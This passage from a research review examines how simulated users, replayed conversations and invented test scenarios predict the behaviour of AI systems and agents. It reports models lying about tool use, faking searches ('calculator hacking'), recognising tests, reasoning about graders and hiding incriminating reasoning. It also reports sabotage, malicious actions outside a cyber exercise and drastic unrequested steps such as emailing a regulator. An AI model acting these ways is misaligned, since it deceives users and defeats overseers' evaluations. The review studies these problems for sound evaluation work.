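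| Age | Standard American English: success rate | Standard American English: calibration error | African American Vernacular English: success rate | African American Vernacular English: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success of speakers of African American Vernacular English after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 19 percentage points, but the study had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English that age. Because race and dialect coincide in these groups, the study can't separate the effect of how people wrote from other differences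 between the groups.

The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out real differences. A group of 40 people doing four tasks each produces 160 conversations, so a difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point range among the younger participants.

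The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. The rate for speakers of Standard American English is almost the same, at 50.6%. But the calibration error for this group is 11.7, because the simulated rates were too low at some levels and too high at others. Chance also adds to the calibration error. In a group of 40 people, each level has about 27 conversations, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 7 points. The two dialect groups as a whole are larger than that, and the difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is probably too wide to be chance alone.

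Messages from the two dialect groups were similar in length, averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words, and in politeness. 19.1% and 19.7% of them were polite, compared with 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer could therefore match a simulator's politeness and message length to both groups and still miss this difference in errors.

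Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user alone. For the human conversations, they attributed 24.5% to the agent alone and 62.2% to the user alone.

### Why the hardest tasks looked too hard

In the User-Sim Index study, most simulated customers made the agent's job easier. Here, by contrast, the agent succeeded on the hardest tasks 30.8% of the time with American participants but 0% of the time in simulation, so the simulator made those tasks look too hard.

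Part of this difference comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. The hardest tasks were those the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and a measured success rate of zero can't be too high. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Some of the hardest tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, even with the same simulated customer. Similarly, a simulated success rate of 100% can't be too low. Running the simulator another five times on the chosen tasks would show how much of the difference comes from this selection.

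Selection can't easily explain the result at the 60% level, where the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants. Repeating the simulated runs would probably give a rate near 60% or slightly higher, since the average over all 115 shopping tasks was 67.8%. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could explain much of the gap.

Across all six levels, the agent succeeded with 45.2% of the American participants, compared with 50% in simulation. The simulated customer was again easier to serve overall, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier study.

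### A similar spread for a different reason

Seshadri and colleagues also kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Success rate on all 115 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range of 9 percentage points is close to the 11-point gap between the two dialect groups, but this does not mean that using all four models would cover the differences between people. A range shows only how far apart the results are, not which tasks failed or why. One simulated customer might do better than another because it follows its instructions more exactly, while the agent might do worse with one group of people because it misunderstands how they describe a product. In that case, using both simulated customers would not reveal the misunderstanding.

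The task sets also differed, since the models played customers in all 115 tasks while people completed only 18, chosen to balance difficulty. The newer models may also have seen τ-bench during training, which could account for some of the range. A better test would run all four models on the 18 tasks and check whether any model fails where a particular group of people fails.

### People asking for medical advice

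Doctors and researchers led from the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial on decisions with more serious consequences. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

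The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two scenarios each and randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each condition produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the people with simulated patients:

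| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right response about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

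Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms in only seven of those. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct.

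The simulated patients were also too consistent. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never. To check whether the simulation identified the scenarios that people found hard, they fitted a straight line to the human and simulated scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For choosing the right response, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. All-or-nothing scores would make the slope shallow even if the simulation ranked the scenarios correctly. But for naming a relevant condition, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no sign that the simulation predicted which scenarios were hard. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios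 per model.

The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a newer model to interview simulated psychiatric patients, then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 matched pairs of interviews. Independent psychiatrists rated the trained model above the original in 76.7% of pairs. The trained model had also scored higher with simulated patients (0.706 compared with 0.379).

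In the psychiatric study, simulation correctly showed which of two models was better. That is easier than predicting how often people will get the right answer. The psychiatrists also knew which facts mattered and when a patient would reveal them, while members of the public can leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters.

### How much results vary between populations

Psychologists have long debated whether results from one population apply to others. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their field relied too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They reviewed evidence that such people are often unusual, for instance in how they share money in experimental games and how strongly they see some optical illusions.

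Many Labs 2, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2018, found less variation. It repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings replicated, and effect sizes depended more on the experiment than on who took part. More Western and less Western samples gave similar results on the whole.

The two findings are compatible, because most of the Many Labs 2 experiments measured a difference between two versions of a task, and two populations can have different average scores but respond similarly to a change. For example, one agent might succeed 60% of the time with one group and 45% with another, while a second agent succeeds 50% and 35% of the time. The first agent is ten percentage points better with both groups. Testing with people from one country may therefore be enough to choose between two agents, but not to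 predict how often the chosen agent will fail elsewhere. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, so we can't tell from their study whether this holds for τ-bench.

### Describing a person to a model

An easier approach is to tell the simulator whom to imitate. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulated customer a name typical of a country and a city in that country, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. When they instead told the simulated customer to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

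These changes may be partly chance, because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels each time. After the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. But if the agent succeeds on a task half the time, a second set of five runs has about a 75% chance of putting that task at a different level, even with the same instructions.

Demographic traits can't explain most of the differences between people. Hu and Collier found that personal traits usually explain less than 10% of the variance in people's judgments of text, according to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026). If traits explain 10%, the standard deviation among people with the same traits is still √0.9, or about 95%, of the standard deviation among everyone. A simulator that gave every person with the same traits their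 typical answer would produce a standard deviation only √0.1, or about 32%, as large as the real one.

*The Average Patient* (2026) measured this loss of variety by having 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients with mild to severe symptoms. It compared each model's answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Real people reach the same total in different ways. For example, one sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. The models tended to report a moderate amount of nearly every symptom, and their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's.

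The paper also gives an upper limit on variety. If Π is the description a model receives and X₁ to X_K are its answers to K questions, then

H(X₁, …, X_K) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(X_k | Π)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The first term on the right is the variety in the descriptions, and the second is the randomness in each answer for a given description. Naming one of four severity levels adds at most two bits. Models also tend to give the same answer each time, which keeps the second term small. More randomness would increase the variety, but the symptoms would no longer occur together as they do in real patients.

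This affects tests as well as questionnaires. When simulated patients report almost every symptom, a test can't show whether an agent recognises that a symptom is absent. In interviews, giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation.

Other studies found that detailed information about individuals works better than demographic labels. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes models that received long interviews with about 1,000 people and then predicted their survey answers. The predictions were 85% as accurate as the people's own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. According to Fröhling and colleagues, related work found that accuracy fell sharply when models received only age, gender, race and political ideology. They also cite a study in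 which adding irrelevant details, such as names or favourite colours, lowered performance on some tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

Demographic labels have other drawbacks. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that they may reproduce stereotypes and hide variation within a group. They may also leave the model's tendency to cooperate unchanged. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which role-playing instructions failed to override this tendency. Simulated customers may therefore be similarly patient whatever their demographic label.

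### What paid volunteers leave out

People who play a role are also simulators, and they can be better ones than models. *The Average Patient* used data from a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured, supposedly to get a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, they answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total score. None of the 17 models did so more than 37% as often.

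Still, Bean and colleagues point out that their volunteers did not feel the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Volunteers may also be more patient than real users. In the psychiatric study, the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. A psychiatrist taking part in a study will probably answer 60 questions, but an anxious patient at home might stop after ten.

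Role-play can also cause false alarms. A volunteer can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong lamp, while a real customer usually knows which lamp she wants. Misread instructions may explain some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on human users. If some groups found the written instructions harder to follow than other groups did, part of the gap between groups could come from the test itself.

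One alternative is to study people with a real need. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through a health app. Participants prepared for their own medical appointments. This avoids role-play, but it suits tasks where a bad answer is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Online panels include only people who sign up, and some groups are hard to recruit. Seshadri and colleagues found most of their participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, but in Nigeria they had to ask participants to refer others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another. They also tested only in English.

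Cost matters more for repeated testing than for a single study. Payments to the 1,298 people in the medical trial came to about £2,900 at £2.25 each, not counting replacements, fees or the doctors' time. But collecting the data took almost eight weeks, so a developer who wants to test every new version of a model would have to wait that long each time or recruit much faster.

Tests with people are also too small to find rare failures. The medical trial included 1,800 responses from people using models. If a type of failure never appeared in 1,800 independent conversations, it could still occur in as many as one in 600. Researchers also can't ethically expose a person in crisis to an untested system. Partly for this reason, Schmidgall and colleagues had psychiatrists play the patients. They also simulated 256 difficult cases meant to provoke unsafe advice. In those cases, the trained model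 underestimated the urgency of a serious risk 12.9% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the original model.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

SureSim corrects many simulated robot trials with a few real ones. The general method, called *prediction-powered inference*, also works for tests with people. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison covering 156 published experiments that shows why a correction is needed. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that people had not shown.

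A refined version of the method starts from the human average and uses the simulator to adjust it:

estimate = Ȳ − λ (f̄_paired − f̄_all)

Ȳ is the average result with people. f̄_paired is the simulator's average for the cases those people completed, and f̄_all is its average over a much larger set of cases. The weight λ determines how much the simulator affects the estimate.

Suppose that an agent succeeds with 62% of 200 people. In simulation, it succeeds on 74% of those people's tasks and 78% of all tasks. The people's tasks were probably slightly harder than average, so the estimate should rise. It becomes 62 + 4 = 66% with λ = 1, and 63% with λ = 0.25. The simulator's average error cancels out, as it does in SureSim.

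When the simulated sample is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)

where n is the number of people, σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, which gives σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. SureSim in effect fixes λ at 1 and needs a correlation of about 0.5, but with the best λ any correlation helps a little. The best simulator in the CUE comparison had a correlation of about 0.25 with individual human results, so it could reduce the number of people needed by 0.25², or about 6%. In practice the saving would be slightly smaller, because researchers have to estimate λ from the same human sample.

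Studies that used the method with surveys and experiments found modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe one by Broska and colleagues on moral dilemmas, and another, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), on two social surveys. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied it to 83 questions from two large American surveys. They compared language models with ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys. The table gives the increase in effective sample size, which is how much larger a survey of people alone would have to be for the same precision:

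| Study | Source of predictions | Increase in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues, moral dilemmas | Language model | up to 13% |
| *Valid Survey Simulations*, social surveys | Language model | up to 14% |
| Wei and Zhu, health questions | Statistical model | 12.2% |
| Wei and Zhu, health questions | Language model | 2.6% |
| Wei and Zhu, opinion questions | Statistical model | 7.5% |
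| Wei and Zhu, opinion questions | Language model | 2.8% |

SureSim reduced the number of real robot trials needed by 20% to 25%, which is equivalent to getting 25% to 33% more trials from the same amount of real testing. People's answers are harder to predict, partly because the same person may answer differently on another day. Language models are most useful when no earlier data exist. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as accurately as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people's answers.

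The correction works only for the population that the human sample represents. In the four-country study, the simulated success rate was 50%. Correcting it with data from speakers of Standard American English alone would give 50.6%, which is about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Adding more simulated conversations would make this wrong figure look more precise.

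*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested the correction with samples that contained too many conservatives, men or highly educated people. It notes that if an experiment has similar effects on all groups, even a skewed sample gives nearly the right answer, so the simulator has little to correct. Many Labs 2 suggests that similar effects across groups may be common in psychology.

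Success rates for separate groups are harder to estimate, because each group may have only a few participants. Using the average correction from other groups would bias the estimate if the simulator's errors differ between groups, as they did in the four-country study. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses the other groups only to learn how simulated scores relate to human ones. It then corrects the result with participants from the group being estimated, so each group still needs some. The paper proves that in large samples this improves on the best λ only if the relationship is curved, since λ already accounts for a straight line. For example, simulated scores of 0.6 and 0.9 might both correspond to a human score of 0.5, while a simulated score of 0.3 corresponds to 0.1.

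## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

The developer of a popular chatbot already has records of conversations with far more people than any study could recruit. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described how to replay such conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They also compared their forecasts with the model's behaviour after release, which few studies of simulators do.

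### How deployment simulation works

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message, without the old reply.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
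5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this to three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

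The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, when the real rates already existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The results below use the April forecasts.

### What the forecasts got right

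A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's usual evidence comes from *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and *Challenging Prompts* in 7 of 13 (54%).

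Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, both close to chance.

The researchers also measured each forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of two if the real rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

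### What they got wrong

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change, so that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, and it did not. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

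| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed it. But replay did worse than that forecast on fabricated facts, by about as much as it did better on lying about tools. It also did worse on calculator hacking, which made it less accurate overall.

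The correlation of 0.91 looks less impressive beside the same baseline. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both. As with the robot policies, a high correlation is easy to reach because the values range so widely. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it reasoned that it was in a test.

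Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where it mattered, since its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those behaviours favours replay, because a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5-fold for each of them. Replay was closer for only three of the other nine behaviours, and nobody knows before the release which group a behaviour will fall into.

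The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, at 35,200 cases per 100 million replies rather than 1,700.

Yet replay did well at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Researchers later searched replayed GPT-5.1 conversations and found that the search would have exposed the behaviour before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which suggests that any it missed occurred at most about three times per 100,000 replies. This limit assumes that the automated search detects anything that appears at least ten times.

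### Different conversations or a different environment

A replay forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently, or because the replay runs the model under different conditions from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 reply again in its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / real rate)

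The first factor compares GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations, so it measures the change in conversations. The second compares replayed and real replies by the same model in the same conversations, so it measures the mismatch between the replayed and real environments. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

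The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that replay used different software from ChatGPT to run the model, and they have since fixed this.

A developer can look for environment errors before a release by replaying the current model in its own conversations. For GPT-5.2, the replay produced a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion changes it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. SureSim similarly uses real robot trials to correct simulated ones. But the correction reduces the typical error across all nine kinds of disallowed content only from about 1.5-fold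 to 1.4-fold, because the gap between simulated and real rates for one model does not always carry over to the next.

Changes in the conversations also matter. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

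### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car on a simulated road, a language model can detect that it is in a simulation, and it may then behave differently. Evaluation awareness is therefore a separate fidelity gap. Even if a simulator reproduces everything that matters to the task, a harmless detail such as an exam-style question can change the result by revealing that it is a test.

The error can go in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes a model that recognises its surroundings as simulated from one that recognises the purpose of the test. The first may misbehave because it expects no real consequences, so the test overstates the danger. The second may behave well because it expects to be judged, so the test understates the danger.

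Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also used language models to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
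|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional evaluations included coding problems, math questions and situations that might lead the model to deceive. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

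Replay removes most of these clues. But similar average rates do not prove that a model can't tell a replayed conversation from a real one, since the detector could be reacting to different conversations in each set. This experiment was also an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies.

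*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that traces of the earlier model are hard to remove. The researchers had six models generate real-world coding conversations and judge one another's. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. After the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones by the judging model, the original writer still explained 8% to 11% of the variation. The study did not test whether models behave differently when they notice such traces.

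Li and colleagues also asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. If you pick one test and one real conversation at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the test as more test-like 89% of the time, and the weakest two do so 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The models were asked to make this distinction, and they probably notice tests less often when unprompted.

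OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that newer models are more likely to recognize replayed tasks as tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Several models produced the original work, so part of Astra's difference from it may reflect Astra's habits of reasoning. Metagaming was almost equally common in the replayed and original work.

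In these tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness of a test. This makes it less likely that Astra only behaved better because it recognised the test, but OpenAI could only identify those tasks if the models wrote down what they noticed. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Graders that read the reasoning could therefore miss the same misbehaviour both in the forecast and after release, and the two rates would still agree.

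### Simulated software tools

A chatbot's next reply depends mainly on the conversation. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times before it answers, and each result depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original task. An unreleased agent tested on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to write the tools' responses. They gave it four kinds of help:

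- the original run, so that a repeated request could get the original response, including any error message;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past requests to tools and the responses to them;
- access to online services that let it read data but not change anything.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

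A result near 50% could mean the simulation is excellent or the judge is poor. The researchers tried to rule out a poor judge by alternately improving the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. In the September test of Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings won 42.6% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because both the judge and the agent had changed.

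Realistic endings can also contain wrong data. Liu and colleagues found models that wrote normal-looking replies but corrupted the records behind them, so comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates were roughly within the margins of error of the real ones.

Replay may predict what an agent will attempt better than what it will achieve. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five phone-operating agents on 50 misuse tasks, comparing results from recorded runs with results on a physical phone. The two methods agreed on whether the agent refused in 89.6% of the 250 cases. But they disagreed on the overall outcome in 141 cases, and in 113 of those the agent had succeeded on the phone. Using only the recordings would have greatly underestimated how often misuse succeeds.

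### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Replayed conversations rarely include a chance for the model to sabotage a competitor or copy its own files to another computer. Testers have to invent such situations to find out what an agent would do in them. Many use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the *auditor*, makes up a scenario and simulates the user and the software tools.

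Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make these scenarios harder to recognise. They showed a copy of the tested model one invented conversation and one real one, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often it chose the invented one, so 50% would again mean it couldn't tell them apart.

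In their first method, *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts several versions of everything it is about to do. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the most realistic version. The table shows the win rates:

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
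| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second method, *DISH*, runs the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use. DISH raised the win rate in coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining both methods worked best for every model.

A scenario may look artificial because the situation is extreme or because the auditor simulates the surroundings badly. To separate these causes, Ahlqvist and colleagues began some tests with the opening message of a real coding session and let the auditor invent the rest. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. Even with ordinary tasks, these models could usually identify the simulation.

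Making the tests more realistic also made them serve their purpose less well, because the auditor softened or dropped the situation it was supposed to create. A language model graded how well the GPT-5.5 tests followed their instructions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared realism with breadth. At a similar cost, the auditor could either refine a single 30-turn conversation or use 235 turns to try several continuations. The worst behaviour it found by trying several continuations was more serious than in the refined conversations, but the conversations were less realistic. Even the most realistic continuation had a win rate of 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement. It is unclear which approach found more of the failures that would occur in real use, because the study had no real failures to compare with.

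### When measured sabotage falls to near zero

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar tested Google's Gemini agents with Gram, a tool similar to Petri. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured rate of sabotage to near zero.

If the agents sabotaged work only because the setting was obviously artificial, the earlier results were false alarms and the lower rate is more accurate. A lower rate after removing nudges may not be more accurate, because real users sometimes nudge agents too, for instance by telling them to succeed at any cost. The real rate of sabotage depends on how often they do.

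Suppose one real session in 10,000 puts this kind of pressure on an agent, and the agent then sabotages the work 5% of the time. A test that always includes the pressure gives a rate of 5%, which is 10,000 times the real rate. A thousand tests without the pressure would probably show no sabotage. But a service with ten million sessions a month would still have about 50 cases of sabotage in that time.

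A small change in a test's instructions can have a large effect on a model's behavior. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. How often real instructions are that clear largely determines which figure is closer to reality.

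Making tests more realistic does not always reduce misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, with critique refinement, a general score for worrying behaviour fell for GPT-5.5 but rose for the other three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic tests never created that combination, so they can't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it arose in real use.

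Realistic tests may have hidden a failure in another model, but with Sonnet 4.6 they revealed one that the ordinary tests had missed. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but often complied when they were part of routine work.

The Gram result could thus include both false alarms and hidden failures. Testers could tell them apart by changing realism and nudges one at a time. If agents stop sabotaging work when the setting becomes realistic but the nudges remain, the original results were probably false alarms. If they stop only when the nudges are removed, the failure is real but depends on the nudges, and the next step is to find out how often real users nudge agents in this way.

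### Older conversations in place of recent ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

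More conversations of the same age would not reduce the error much. For a behaviour that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, chance alone causes an error of only about 10%, so most of the error must come from changes in how people use chatbots. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for six behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the work that people now give to agents.

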